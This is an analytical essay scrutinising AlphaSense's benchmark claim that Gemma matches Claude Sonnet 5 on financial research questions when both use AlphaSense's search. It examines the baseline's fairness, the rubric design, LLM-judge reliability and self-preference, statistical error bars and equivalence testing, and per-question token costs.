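AlphaSense sells the search system that it found so important. Its staff also wrote the questions, built the baseline and designed the grading. Ackerson and Campos are open about the commercial purpose, and write "that's the business we're in" about the need to adapt to new models. Some of the company's claims go well beyond its data. The article ends with the claim that AlphaSense's retrieval makes "any model 2x better", but no model in the table scored as high as 2, and only Opus 4.8 has a published comparison with its own performance on vector search. In the interview that 赵 reported, Ackerson spoke of results three times better from using leading models with AlphaSense's data and tools.

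AlphaSense has a reasonable reply, because every system in the August comparison of models, including the baseline, searched the same documents. The company gave up the advantage of its licensed library for the test, and Ackerson and Campos argue that customers therefore benefit more than the results show. They also reported that their own product, AlphaSense Search, failed to restrain Opus 5.

The baseline may still be unfair even though it used the same documents, because Ackerson and Campos do not report which embedding model it used, how long the passages were or how many the model received. Such details can matter a great deal. In tests by Hsu and colleagues, much of the apparent weakness of keyword search came from a poor configuration. They changed two settings of the BM25 formula, which control how much repeated words count and how strongly the formula corrects for document length,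 and GPT-5.4's accuracy on a sample of 100 questions rose from 64% to 82%. With these settings and better tools for reading the results, GPT-5 got 75% on the full set using keyword search, slightly better than the 73% it had got with vector search in the original set-up, by the same grading.

AlphaSense's baseline may have a similar weakness. The documents have dates, so a competent team could add a date filter to vector search without building anything like AlphaSense Search. That might close a good part of the gap, because the baseline retrieved so much old material. The grading also favours AlphaSense's approach, because about 40% of the positive weight in the evidence rubrics goes to dates, the authority of sources and their breadth. Analysts do care about all three, but AlphaSense Search ranks by two of them and vector search ranks by neither. The 1.7:1 ratio is therefore best read as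 the advantage over a very simple system, and a firm with a well-built search system should expect a smaller one.

These doubts mostly concern the gap between AlphaSense Search and the baseline, and a stronger baseline would lower Gemma's and Sonnet 5's scores equally. AlphaSense does not sell either model and has no obvious reason to want Gemma to match Sonnet 5 in particular. It does benefit from the idea that a cheap model with its search system can do the work of an expensive one, since that supports the article's argument and could reduce what AlphaSense pays for models.

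## How answer quality was scored

The score of 1.34 for Gemma and Sonnet 5 also depends on the rubrics that AlphaSense fixed in advance and on the model judges that applied them.

### From question to rubric

AlphaSense's rubric generator, presumably a language model, receives only the question, the date for which the answer has to be right, and two signals that indicate how much recency and breadth matter. It isn't given any answers, which Ackerson and Campos say keeps the grading from drifting toward whatever the models write. It isn't given any documents either, so it can require a same-store sales figure for Domino's but can't specify that the right figure is 3.1%.

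Each requirement in a rubric falls under one of seven headings, which the article calls axes.

| Axis | What the judges look for |
|---|---|
| Explicit | Everything the question asks for outright, such as each company, measure and period |
| Implicit | What a good analyst would add, such as a standard caveat or a conflict between sources |
| Temporal | Evidence that is recent enough for its type; a fresh news item can't replace the latest filing |
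| Authority | Filings, transcripts and expert calls before broker research, and broker research before news and the web |
| Breadth | Independent sources and a range of views; several articles about one press release count as one source |
| References | Specific numbers, dates, quotations and named sources |
| Synthesis | Evidence that connects sources like for like, with the same definitions, periods and units |

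Each requirement also has a nonzero whole-number weight from −5 to +5. Requirements with a weight of 4 or 5 are "mandatory", though the article mentions no consequence of missing one beyond the lost points. Negative weights are for typical failures, such as finding nothing about a company that the question names. AlphaSense never deducts points for old, weak or narrow sources, but a system that relies on them misses the points for better ones.

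Harder questions have longer rubrics. A simple lookup has three to five requirements, the question about smart meters in India has 29, and the maximum is 60. A question about revenue per available hotel room has 23: six mandatory requirements worth 26 points, 14 optional ones worth 36, and three penalties totaling −7.

This design closely resembles one that Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ResearchRubrics*, used to grade long research reports. They worked mostly at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and tests for AI models. Their scheme has the same range of weights, the same half credit for partly meeting a requirement, and four of the same axes (explicit, implicit, references and synthesis). They also publish a formula for turning points into a grade, which AlphaSense does not:

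$$S = \frac{\sum_i w_i m_i}{\sum_{w_i > 0} w_i}$$

Here *w* is the weight of a requirement, and *m* is 1 if the judge considers it met, 0.5 if partly met and 0 if not. For a penalty, "met" means the failure occurred. The denominator is the highest possible number of points, so a perfect report gets a grade of 1.

### Seven restaurant companies, 35 points

The rubric for the same-store sales question has a maximum of 35 points. An answer earns 4 points for each of the seven companies for which it gives dated commentary or figures for the second quarter, up to 28. It earns 5 more for using primary documents from the right weeks and 2 more for using at least two kinds of source. The judges deduct 5 points if the system found nothing on at least one company, and 3 if what it found on any company is too vague.

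| What the system found | Points | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Good primary evidence on all seven companies | 28 + 5 + 2 | 35 |
| The same, plus 50 irrelevant documents | 28 + 5 + 2 | 35 |
| Exact figures for all seven, but only in broker notes | 28 | 28 |
| Good primary evidence on six, nothing on the seventh | 24 + 5 + 2 − 5 | 26 |
| Good primary evidence on five, nothing on the other two | 20 + 5 + 2 − 5 | 22 |

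The system that missed one company scores 26/35, or 74%, under the formula above. The first missing company lowers the score by nine points and the second by only four, because the judges apply the penalty once. Most analysts would probably agree that missing any of the seven companies is serious, but they might be more surprised that a system with only broker notes scores higher than one that found the companies' own documents for six of the seven.

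The rubric largely omits half of the request. The analyst wants 14 lines, seven of them about the full year, but the requirements for the individual companies cover only the second quarter. Full-year figures matter mainly for the 5 points for primary documents, so a system that found nothing about the full year could still get at least 30 of the 35 points.

The dates also cause a problem. The primary documents must come from between 1 May and 13 July 2026, but McDonald's normally reports its second quarter in late July or early August, so its actual figure probably hadn't been published yet. The judges can accept commentary instead, such as an executive's remarks on how the quarter began. But a generator that sees no documents can't distinguish between a figure that a system failed to find and one that was still unpublished.

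The example's explanation of the grading also mislabels the Domino's requirement as C04. In the rubric, Domino's is C03 and Wendy's is C04. The wrong label probably comes from the order of the question, where Domino's is fifth, which is C04 when counting from zero. Both requirements are worth 4 points, so the error doesn't change any totals.

Authority and breadth account for 7 of this rubric's 35 points, or 20%. No requirement falls under the temporal axis, although several include dates. In AlphaSense's rubrics generally, the three axes together account for about 40% of the points. Their share may be lower here because the question is a plain request for facts.

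### What 1.34 measures

The restaurant rubric is for grading evidence, while the 1.34 is a score for answers. AlphaSense has not shown an answer rubric in the same detail, but the two rubrics probably differ in important ways. The evidence rubric can't be used to check whether the answer has 14 lines or copies a figure correctly, and it doesn't penalize irrelevant documents, which can still harm the answer. The answer grading seems to reflect at least some of this harm, since Claude Opus 5, which retrieved too many documents, scored below Opus 4.8.

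AlphaSense also leaves out the baseline's actual grade, so readers can't tell how good an answer with a score of 1.34 is. If AlphaSense divided each model's median grade by the baseline's, and no grade can exceed 100%, then GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 1.73 means that the baseline's median grade was at most 58%. Gemma's and Sonnet 5's would be at most 77%. They could be much lower. If the baseline's was 30%, theirs would be about 40%.

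Relative answer quality also doesn't measure how often a model makes errors. An answer that leaves out Wendy's could get a similar grade to one that gives a wrong figure for it, but the wrong figure is more dangerous because the reader may not notice it. The median hides a model's worst answers, so Gemma and Sonnet 5 could have the same median even if one failed badly on a quarter of the questions and the other almost never did.

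Another finance test shows how far rubric scores and accuracy can diverge. *BIGFINANCEBENCH* (Wang, Meinhardt and colleagues, 2026) reported both for ten models on 928 questions. Most of the researchers worked at Rogo, which makes AI software for financial research. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had rubric scores between 58.5% and 58.8%, but their final answers were correct 41.5%, 44.3% and 38.4% of the time, respectively. Gemini 3.1 Pro was 8.7 points more accurate than Gemini 3 Flash but scored 2.3 points lower on the rubrics. The two measures usually ranked models in the same order, so a tie on rubrics is some evidence of similar accuracy, but accuracy could still differ by several points.

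### Why fix the rubric first?

AlphaSense wrote its rubrics in advance and kept them fixed, so every model had to meet the same requirements. If the graders had decided what mattered after reading the answers, they could have assumed that whatever a fluent answer left out was unimportant.

*SoK* (2026), a survey of ways to grade legal answers, reports that a detailed rubric written for the specific task does more than anything else to bring automatic graders into line with human ones. The survey also favours rubrics because people can check and dispute each requirement. AlphaSense has published only one of its rubrics, so outsiders can do this only for that one. A reader needs no special expertise to see that it neglects the full-year figures, and any similar gaps in the other rubrics would be just as easy to find if AlphaSense published them.

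Fixing a rubric early doesn't ensure that it is good. At Scale AI, people wrote and reviewed all 2,593 requirements by hand. When Sharma and colleagues had a language model expand and rephrase them, agreement between the judges and human graders fell from 0.72–0.76 to 0.51–0.56, where 1 is perfect. The model had added qualifiers and examples that shifted the emphasis. AlphaSense generates its requirements from scratch, which is a different task, so any loss of agreement might be smaller or larger. Ackerson and Campos don't mention any human review of the rubrics.

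### Grading without the right answer

The lack of correct figures to check answers against may be a more serious weakness. Wang and colleagues had 52 finance professionals write their questions, and each rubric includes exact values, such as "$410.5m" for a company's adjusted operating profit. A second expert redid each calculation. Their judges only had to compare figures. AlphaSense's judges have to decide for themselves whether a figure is right, unless the answer rubric contains information that the evidence rubric lacks. They might compare the answer with the passages the system found, but AlphaSense doesn't say whether they do, and that comparison wouldn't catch a figure correctly copied from the wrong document.

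*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026) tests how much a reference answer helps with grading. Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, a small OpenAI model, answered 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams and then graded all the answers. Lin ran each model at three levels of reasoning effort, which made six writers and six judges. With the full rubric, the choice of judge hardly changed the marks, even when Lin used more expensive models such as Claude Opus 5.

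Lin then regraded the answers to 12 of the questions with parts of the rubric missing. Removing the detailed criteria but keeping the official answer made no measurable difference. When Lin removed the official answer as well, marks rose by 7% of the maximum. The differences between the writers shrank, to about a third of their original size on questions that a judge could check only against the official answer. A measure of how much the marks depend on the answers rather than on the choice of judge fell from 0.89 to 0.63.

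Judges who can't check the answers tend to give everyone similar marks, which matters for Gemma and Sonnet 5 because the grading could explain some of the crowding between 1.29 and 1.34 in AlphaSense's table. But AlphaSense's judges do have detailed criteria, and Lin had criteria without an official answer for only a few essay questions. On those, the six writers' scores differed by no more than 4% of the maximum score. Lin couldn't determine whether the essays were equally good or the judges couldn't tell them apart. AlphaSense's judges did separate GPT-5.6 Sol from the rest, so they can evidently recognise at least large differences.

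### Agreement with experts

AlphaSense reports no comparison between its judges and human analysts. Other tests suggest that good model judges agree with experts about as often as experts agree with each other, at least when experts wrote the rubrics. *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) had models and pairs of experts grade answers to 101 finance and law tasks, one requirement at a time. It measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The experts' kappa with each other was 0.59. Two OpenAI models reached 0.60 with the experts, and Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 0.54. *LexRubric* (2026), a test of legal tasks, reports a kappa of 0.59 between its judge and three legal experts, who agreed with the judge 79% of the time.

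A verdict on a single requirement is therefore quite unreliable, whether a model or a person makes it. Averaging over 245 questions with many requirements each largely cancels out random errors, but not systematic ones, which depend on what the judges have to grade.

Sharma and colleagues found that model judges' agreement with human graders was about 20 points lower when the judges could award half credit, as AlphaSense's can, than when they had to choose between met and not met. Part of that drop is unavoidable, because three options leave more room for disagreement than two. Model judges also tend to be strict. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) found that three leading models were less likely than experts to judge that an answer met a requirement. Strictness affects AlphaSense's scores less than it would affect absolute grades, because it also lowers the grade of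 the baseline they are measured against.

Models wrote all of the answers in AlphaSense's test, and such answers may be harder to judge than answers written by people. In *BenGER* (2026), a test of German legal reasoning, a small OpenAI model passed a statistical test for replacing a human grader on human-written solutions but failed it on model-written ones. The correlation between its marks and the expert's for the correctness of the result fell from 0.76 to 0.62.

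Campos co-wrote the study closest to AlphaSense's method, *The Great Nugget Recall* (Pradeep, Campos and colleagues, 2025), before he joined the company. In the study, a language model listed the facts that a good answer should contain and then checked answers for them. Assessors from NIST, the US standards institute, did the same work by hand, and the researchers compared how the two methods ranked 45 sets of answers from competing systems. The rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was 0.89 when the assessors edited lists that the model had drafted and 0.73 when they wrote their own.

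Ignoring ties, a correlation of 0.73 means that the two methods put about 86% of all pairs of systems in the same order. AlphaSense's nine models make 36 pairs. At the same level of agreement, human graders would reverse about five of them, most likely pairs with similar scores. Four models score within 0.05 of Gemma, so its exact rank means little, even before allowing for chance in the choice of questions.

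Agreement was much weaker on single questions, with average correlations between 0.36 and 0.54. Pradeep and colleagues concluded that their method could compare systems but not diagnose individual answers. Their method also had an advantage over AlphaSense's because the model drew up its lists from relevant documents, so the lists contained actual facts. The results are good evidence that automatic grading can find large differences between systems, but weaker evidence that two systems with the same score are equally good.

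### Preferences for a model family or for length

AlphaSense's judges may also favour some models over others. Language models tend to prefer their own answers and those of related models, and fixed rubrics reduce this tendency without removing it. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested 12 judges, including earlier Gemma and Claude models, in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*. They began with coding tasks, where running the code shows whether it meets each requirement. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 78% more likely to wrongly mark a failed requirement as met when judging its own code than when judging an unrelated model's. Gemma 3 27B showed no clear preference for its own code.

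Pombal and colleagues compared each judge with the majority vote of a panel of five models on medical conversations, where no program can check the answers. Relative to its general strictness, GPT-5 scored its own answers too high by 4.6 points out of 100. It also scored Claude Sonnet 4.5 too high by 2.0 points and Gemma 3 27B too low by 2.6, which shifted the comparison between those two models by 4.6 points in Claude's favor. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 or even Gemma 3 27B was the judge, the shift was between one and two points, again in Claude's favor.

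If AlphaSense's judges have the same bias, Gemma's answers were slightly better than Sonnet 5's despite the tie. A judge from Google's family of models might instead inflate Gemma's scores. A 4.6-point swing on an answer that deserves 60 points is about 8%, roughly the gap between Gemma and Kimi K3 in AlphaSense's table. Ackerson and Campos don't name the judges, so readers can't tell whether such a bias affected the results. Pombal's tests also used different models and covered a different subject.

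Other studies disagree about how much rubrics help. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), another medical study, judges ranked their own answers 1.22 places higher than other judges did when they had a rubric, and 1.26 places higher without one. Lin found that judges did not favor their own model family. Both Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna gave Sonnet 5's answers slightly higher marks, and the gap was smaller when Sonnet 5 was the judge. The studies may differ because Lin's judges had official answers for most questions.

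The choice of judge can change a ranking even when judges don't favor models from their own family. Wang and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as judges. Opus's scores were 5.3 points higher than Gemini's for GPT-5.5, but only 1.9 points higher for Opus's own answers. GPT-5.5 ranked first when Opus was the only judge and third when Gemini was. The two judges agreed almost perfectly on whether final answers were correct, where they had a reference answer.

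Using a panel of judges, such as the three that Vals AI uses for its finance test, makes the result depend less on any one model. Pombal and colleagues found that a panel reduced self-preference but didn't eliminate it. They also found far more self-preference when judges chose between two answers than when they graded each answer against a rubric. Self-preference could therefore affect AlphaSense's preference ratios if its judges compared answers directly. It probably had little effect on the 1.7:1 ratio, because Opus 4.8 seems to have written the answers on both sides. The ratios for GPT-5.6 Sol are more likely to be affected.

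Length is probably a smaller problem. Sharma and colleagues found that longer reports got somewhat higher grades, with correlations of about 0.24 to 0.28 for two of the three systems they tested, but this may be because longer reports met more of the requirements. Lin's results support this explanation. On any one question, the longer answers usually scored higher, but Sonnet 5's answers were 2.3 times as long as GPT-5.6 Luna's and got almost the same average mark. If AlphaSense's answer rubrics work similarly, Sonnet 5 gained little from any extra length. The rubrics might also fail to penalise it for padding, though an analyst who asked for 14 lines would not want any.

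To settle these questions, AlphaSense would need analysts to grade some of the answers without knowing which model wrote them. *LexRubric* needed only three experts and 50 questions for this kind of check. The analysts could also count the wrong figures in Gemma's and Sonnet 5's answers. More judges or clearer instructions would not be enough. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying rubrics without human input made judges agree more with each other but not with people.

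## Whether equal scores show equal models

When Ackerson and Campos write that Gemma matches Sonnet 5, "matches" could mean four different things, and each needs its own evidence.

| Meaning of "matches" | What would show it |
|---|---|
| The same median score | One run of each model |
| No detectable difference | An error bar on the difference that includes zero |
| A difference too small to matter | An error bar that lies entirely within a margin chosen beforehand |
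| The same answers | A comparison of the two models' answers to every question |

AlphaSense has published only the median scores from a single July run, without error bars or scores for individual questions. Readers therefore can't tell how much the scores would change with a different set of 245 questions or a second run on the same ones.

An exact tie is also less remarkable than it looks. Five of the nine models scored between 1.29 and 1.34, and at two decimal places there are only six possible scores in that range. If the five scores were spread randomly among those six values, at least two would be identical about nine times in ten.

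### How to put an error bar on a comparison

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) sets out the standard method. Miller, who works at Anthropic, treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger set of possible questions. This suits AlphaSense's case because a buyer cares about the thousands of questions its analysts will ask, not about these 245. Another sample would give somewhat different scores, and the standard error measures how much they would typically differ.

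If two models answered the same questions, Miller recommends subtracting one model's score from the other's on each question and working with the differences. For *n* questions with differences *d*, the standard error of the average difference is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_i (d_i - \bar{d})^2}{n(n-1)}}$$

The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the average difference. If it includes zero, the test has not detected a difference between the models.

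This paired comparison is more precise than comparing two separate averages because some questions are hard for every model. A question about small private drug companies probably lowers both scores, and subtracting one score from the other removes that shared effect. In one of Miller's examples, where the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5, pairing cuts the variance by a third. AlphaSense could make this comparison with data it already has, since calculating a median requires a score for each question.

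Overlap between questions widens the error bar. Miller found that allowing for overlap tripled the standard error on a reading test with several questions about each passage. Two of AlphaSense's 14 sample questions are about oral GLP-1 drugs, and a model that confuses those drugs would probably lose points on both. If the full set has many such overlaps, its 245 questions provide less information than 245 unrelated ones.

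### What 245 questions can resolve

AlphaSense hasn't published how much the gap between two models varies from question to question, so any margin of error has to rest on an assumption. If, for example, the per-question differences averaged zero and followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5 on AlphaSense's scale, the two models' scores would differ by more than 0.5 on about a third of the questions.

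The standard error of the average difference is then 0.5/√245, or 0.032, and the 95% margin is 1.96 times that, about ±0.06. For a bell curve, the median's standard error is about 1.25 times as large, so its margin is about ±0.08. The table shows how the result depends on the assumption.

| Assumed standard deviation | 95% margin, average difference | 95% margin, median difference |
|---|---|---|
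| 0.3 | ±0.04 | ±0.05 |
| 0.5 | ±0.06 | ±0.08 |
| 1.0 | ±0.13 | ±0.16 |

These margins are for the median of the paired differences. Readers of AlphaSense's table can only subtract one model's median from another's, and that difference is usually a little less precise still.

The five models scoring from 1.29 to 1.34 are within 0.05 of each other, so if the standard deviation is 0.5, the test could not rank them. Kimi K3's lead of 0.10 over Gemma would be just large enough to count as a real difference, and GPT-5.6 Sol's lead of 0.39 would be easily large enough. If one model were truly better than another by 0.08, the median comparison would detect the difference only about half the time. The true gap would have to be about 0.11 for an 80% chance of detection.

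Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that formulas like Miller's make error bars too narrow on small tests. In their simulations, where each model's true accuracy was known, 95% intervals contained the true value 92.5% of the time on 100-question tests and less often on smaller ones. They recommend Bayesian methods, which start from a range of plausible accuracies and narrow it using the results. When two models answer the same questions, their method also accounts for the correlation between the models' results.

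Their simulations used right-or-wrong answers and no more than 100 questions, so the error is probably small for a score based on 245 graded answers. AlphaSense could also calculate a range for the median without assuming a bell curve. If it sorted the 245 differences, the range from the 107th to the 139th would contain the true median about 96% of the time. The warning matters more for the small groups within the test, such as the seven forecasting questions.

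### Variation between runs and between judges

A language model can answer the same question differently each time. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates this variation from the variation caused by the choice of test questions. On HumanEval, its example set of 164 programming problems, two models that each solve about half of the problems must differ by 11 percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant. Comparing the models question by question lowers that to 8 points, and also averaging over many answers to each question lowers it to between 2 and 4.

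Across many tests, Wang found that variation in a model's answers to the same question usually added more noise to paired comparisons than the choice of questions did. The questions in those tests all had correct answers, so the finding may not extend to rubric scores. But models in AlphaSense's test also choose their own searches, which gives two runs more ways to diverge. Repeating the run would reduce this noise. Under one set of assumptions that Miller works through, answering each question twice cuts the variance of a model's score by a third and answering four times cuts it by half, but no number of repeats can cut it by more than two-thirds.

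The judges add another kind of error. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, splits the error variance of a comparison into parts. In simplified form, with *n* questions and *m* judges, it is

$$V = \frac{Q}{n} + \frac{J}{m} + \frac{R}{nm}$$

*Q* measures how much the systems' relative performance varies from question to question, *J* measures the judges' tendencies to favour particular systems, and *R* covers the remaining inconsistency in individual grades. Adding questions reduces the *Q* and *R* terms but not the *J* term, so a test with one judge keeps all of the *J* error however many questions it has.

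Anand collected 350,000 grades from nine judges to measure these terms. Among current frontier models, differences between systems accounted for only 1.9% to 4.2% of the variation in scores on three of the four question sets. This raises doubts about AlphaSense's test, but Anand's judges gave one overall mark from 0 to 5, which is cruder than a rubric with up to 60 requirements. When Anand switched one question set to its original grading instructions, with a wider scale and some reference answers, the systems' share of the variation rose from 4.8% to 8.4%. AlphaSense's rubrics may separate models better than either of these grading methods.

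Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found that ordinary standard errors were 53–70% too small because they left out variation from the choice of judge and the wording of its instructions. Correcting an error of that size would widen the illustrative ±0.08 to between ±0.17 and ±0.27. That range probably overstates the uncertainty for Gemma and Sonnet 5, because Messing studied judgements about safety and political ideology, and a judge's general strictness cancels out when two models are compared. Still, ±0.08 is more likely to be too narrow than too wide.

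Anand's judges agreed much more closely when they chose the better of two answers than when they scored them. AlphaSense collects such preferences but has published them only for comparisons with the baseline. It could have judges choose directly between Gemma's and Sonnet 5's answers. Each pair should be shown in both orders, because in Anand's data a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. The margin of error would be about the same as for the earlier preference ratios, so a 55–45 split could still be due to chance.

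### Showing that a difference is small

If the error bar on the difference between two models' scores includes zero, that is only weak evidence that the models are equal, because a small or noisy test produces wide error bars whether or not they differ. In *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) say that mistaking "no detectable difference" for "no difference" is one of the most widespread errors in the scientific literature. They recommend equivalence testing, which can show that any difference is too small to matter.

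The researcher first chooses the smallest difference that would matter, which *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017), a standard primer, calls the smallest effect size of interest. This sets an upper and a lower limit. Two one-sided tests then check whether the true difference could be above the upper limit or below the lower one. If the data rule out both, the two models are equivalent within that margin. In practice, the researcher checks that the 90% confidence interval lies between the limits. The interval is 90% because each test allows a 5% chance of error.

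With the illustrative standard deviation of 0.5 and an observed difference of zero, the 90% interval for the median would be about ±0.07. That is narrow enough to show that Gemma and Sonnet 5 are equivalent within ±0.10, but too wide to show it within ±0.05. If the models are truly equal, a test using averages would need about 210 questions for an 80% chance of showing equivalence within ±0.10, and about 860 for ±0.05. A test using medians would need more, because medians are less precise.

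AlphaSense may already have enough data to support a loose claim of equivalence. How wide a margin is acceptable depends on the buyer. A margin of 0.10 equals the gap between Gemma and Kimi K3, so anyone who would pay extra for Kimi K3's quality would need a smaller one. Margins from other fields can be far too wide. Tomek and colleagues cite the rule for comparing how the body absorbs two drugs, which allows a ratio between 0.80 and 1.25. Under that rule, a model that scored 1.07, barely better than the baseline, would count as equivalent to Sonnet 5, which scored 1.34.

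A buyer who wants to save money only needs to know that Gemma is not meaningfully worse than Sonnet, whether or not it is better. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) describes non-inferiority testing, which checks this for a cheaper or simpler model. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) applies the same approach to claims of equal accuracy for less energy or computing. In its method, the evaluator sets the largest acceptable loss before the test, then checks that the whole 95% interval for the difference excludes any larger loss.

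Claims of equivalence without such a margin are common. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) examined 16 claims that a compressed model was as good as the original. None came with a numerical margin stated in advance or with question-by-question results for the tasks it relied on.

### Five models between 1.29 and 1.34

Sonnet 5 also leads the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 by only 0.04. If the scores show that Gemma is as good as Sonnet 5, they also show that Haiku is nearly as good. However, another finance test does show a gap between the two Claude models.

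The five models may score about the same because they are about equally good at this task. AlphaSense Search may give all of them the right passages, and summarising those passages may be easy enough for any of them. If so, AlphaSense customers have little reason to pay for Sonnet 5 on such questions. Alternatively, the answers may differ in quality, but the test may separate mid-range models poorly once the search is good, because the remaining differences are smaller than the noise or are of a kind the rubrics don't measure.

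Under the illustrative assumptions, the scores of five equal models would typically spread over about 0.07 by chance, slightly more than the 0.05 in the table, so the published scores are consistent with equal models. But models with modest real differences could easily produce the same spread. *PolyRoute* (2026), a test with 322 items, has a similar cluster of five top systems within 2.8 percentage points of one another, and the smallest difference it can reliably detect between them is 3.6 points.

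AlphaSense could begin to separate the two explanations by running one of the five models twice and scoring the runs as if they came from different models. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses this kind of check, along with comparisons with a known real difference. If two runs of Haiku differed by 0.05, the order within the cluster would mean nothing, but if they consistently differed by 0.01, the small gaps might be real.

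The company could also take Sonnet 5's answers, change one important figure in each, and have the judges grade them again. A clear drop in the score would show that the test can detect that kind of error and make the cluster better evidence of equal quality. If the score hardly moved, readers could learn little from the tie about whether the two models get figures right.

Equivalence tests on the five models would then be easier to interpret. *Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2026) gives a convincing example. Its test, on 635 items with a margin of ±5 points, found a system built on GPT-5.3-chat equivalent to GPT-5.2. The test did not establish equivalence for the best GPT-4.1 system, which would have needed a margin of ±12 points. Because the test could reject a weaker system, low sensitivity alone does not explain the positive result. AlphaSense has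 published nothing to show that its test can detect the small differences that would matter within the cluster.

### The same median with different answers

Even if a test convincingly showed that Gemma and Sonnet 5 have equivalent overall scores, they could still give different answers. Singh found 145 cases in which a compressed model was exactly as accurate as its original, but in 128 of them the two got different questions right. In *Benchmark Illusion*, Yang and Wang (2026) compared separately developed models on multiple-choice questions and found that even those with more than 60% accuracy chose different answers on 16–38% of the questions in one large test. Gemma and Sonnet 5 come from different companies and write long answers, so they probably differ at least as much.

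Ackerson and Campos similarly report that no model in their test won a majority of the questions, and that different models did best at extracting figures, screening companies and writing long syntheses. They don't say which model did best at which task, so we can't tell whether Gemma and Sonnet 5 have opposite strengths that a tie could hide.

| Question | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Find a revenue figure | 1.70 | 1.10 |
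| Find a lease figure | 1.60 | 1.20 |
| Screen for companies | 1.34 | 1.34 |
| Summarise an industry | 1.20 | 1.60 |
| Explain a change in trade | 0.30 | 1.70 |

Both models have a median score of 1.34. One very bad answer lowers model A's average to 1.23, compared with 1.39 for model B, but does not affect model A's median. Model A suits a firm that mostly looks up figures, and model B suits one that mostly commissions industry reports.

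AlphaSense's question groups are mostly too small to reveal such patterns reliably. With the same standard deviation of 0.5, the margin of error for the average difference is ±0.12 on the 64 fact lookups and at least ±0.37 on the seven forecasting questions. If AlphaSense used the same questions to choose the best model for each type and to measure the benefit of routing, some of the improvement (from 2.1:1 to 2.8:1) is luck. Ackerson and Campos don't say whether they used separate questions.

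Models with equal scores can also differ in how consistent they are. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) tested models on several wordings of each question. Four models were within 2.8 points in accuracy on school maths problems, but the share of problems they solved reliably across wordings differed by up to 11.1 points. AlphaSense's questions are full of typos and shorthand, so a model sensitive to wording could do well on one analyst's version of a question and badly on a colleague's.

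The direction of the errors matters too when an analyst combines many answers. Yang and Wang simulated two models that read patient records for side effects of a drug, with accuracies of 93.6% and 93.8%. The first tended to miss side effects in patients who took the drug, and the second in patients who didn't. The true effect was 1.0, but the first model's data gave an estimate of 0.37 and the second's gave 1.43. An analyst who uses a model to extract sales forecasts from hundreds of earnings calls runs the same risk if the model misses bad news more often than good.

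To compare serious errors, AlphaSense would have to count them separately, and even then 245 questions might be too few. If Sonnet 5 made 10 serious errors and Gemma made 20, all on different questions, the gap could be due to chance.

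## Where the forty-fold cost difference comes from

Ackerson and Campos don't publish the token counts behind their factor of 40 or the price AlphaSense paid for Gemma. The list prices of a cheap host explain a factor of 17 to 29. Sonnet 5 probably also used more tokens, which could account for the rest. Most of the saving disappears at the list price of Cerebras, whose hardware AlphaSense uses for Gemma.

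### Cost per question

Providers charge one price for input, which is everything the model reads, and a higher one for output, which is everything it writes, including its reasoning. Many also offer a discount on cached input, meaning text that the model processed a short time ago and the provider has stored for reuse. The cost of a question that takes *n* steps is

$$C = \sum_{s=1}^{n} \left( p_{\text{in}} I_s + p_{\text{cache}} H_s + p_{\text{out}} O_s \right)$$

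where *I* is the number of new input tokens in a step, *H* the number of cached ones, *O* the number of output tokens, and each *p* the price of one such token.

Input usually accounts for most of the cost of a search task. The model retains nothing between steps, so the harness has to resend the whole conversation each time. Suppose the question and instructions take up 2,000 tokens, and the model makes four searches that each return 10,000 tokens of passages. It reads 2,000 tokens in the first step, 12,000 in the second and 42,000 in the fifth, when it writes the answer. Over the five steps, that adds up to 110,000 input tokens, of which only 42,000 are new. If the model writes 500 tokens for each search and 2,000 for the answer, the output is 4,000 tokens.

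The input therefore depends heavily on the number of searches. A fifth search would raise it to 162,000 tokens, or 47% more, and eight searches would raise it to 378,000.

AlphaSense reports the median cost per question. The testing firm Artificial Analysis reports the average in *Gemma 4 31B vs Claude Sonnet 4.6*. An average is more useful for budgeting, because a few very long questions can raise the bill without changing the median.

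### Cheap tokens, expensive questions

AlphaSense illustrates the difference between token price and cost per question with Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Kimi K3's tokens are much cheaper than GPT-5.6 Sol's, but it cost more per question because it used many more tokens to gather material.

At the time of the test, Sol cost $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, according to *GPT-5.6 API pricing changes* (2026), a post on OpenAI's developer forum. *Kimi K3 Pricing Explained* (Kimi, 2026) lists $3 and $15 for Kimi K3. At those prices, Kimi K3 would cost more than Sol only if it used at least 1.7 times as many tokens, or twice as many if the cost were all output.

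Kimi K3's extra tokens on AlphaSense's questions must have come mostly from searching or from longer reasoning, because it uses about as many tokens as Sol when the document is supplied. Vals AI's *CorpFin* tests models on 858 questions about credit agreements, the contracts for large corporate loans. Vals AI provides the text, so the models don't search for it. Kimi K3 used about 84,000 tokens per question and Sol about 83,000.

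The comparison has since moved further in Sol's favour. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock announces reduced pricing for OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) reports a price cut to $4 and $20 on 21 August. OpenAI promised to keep those prices until at least 21 November.

### What the list prices explain

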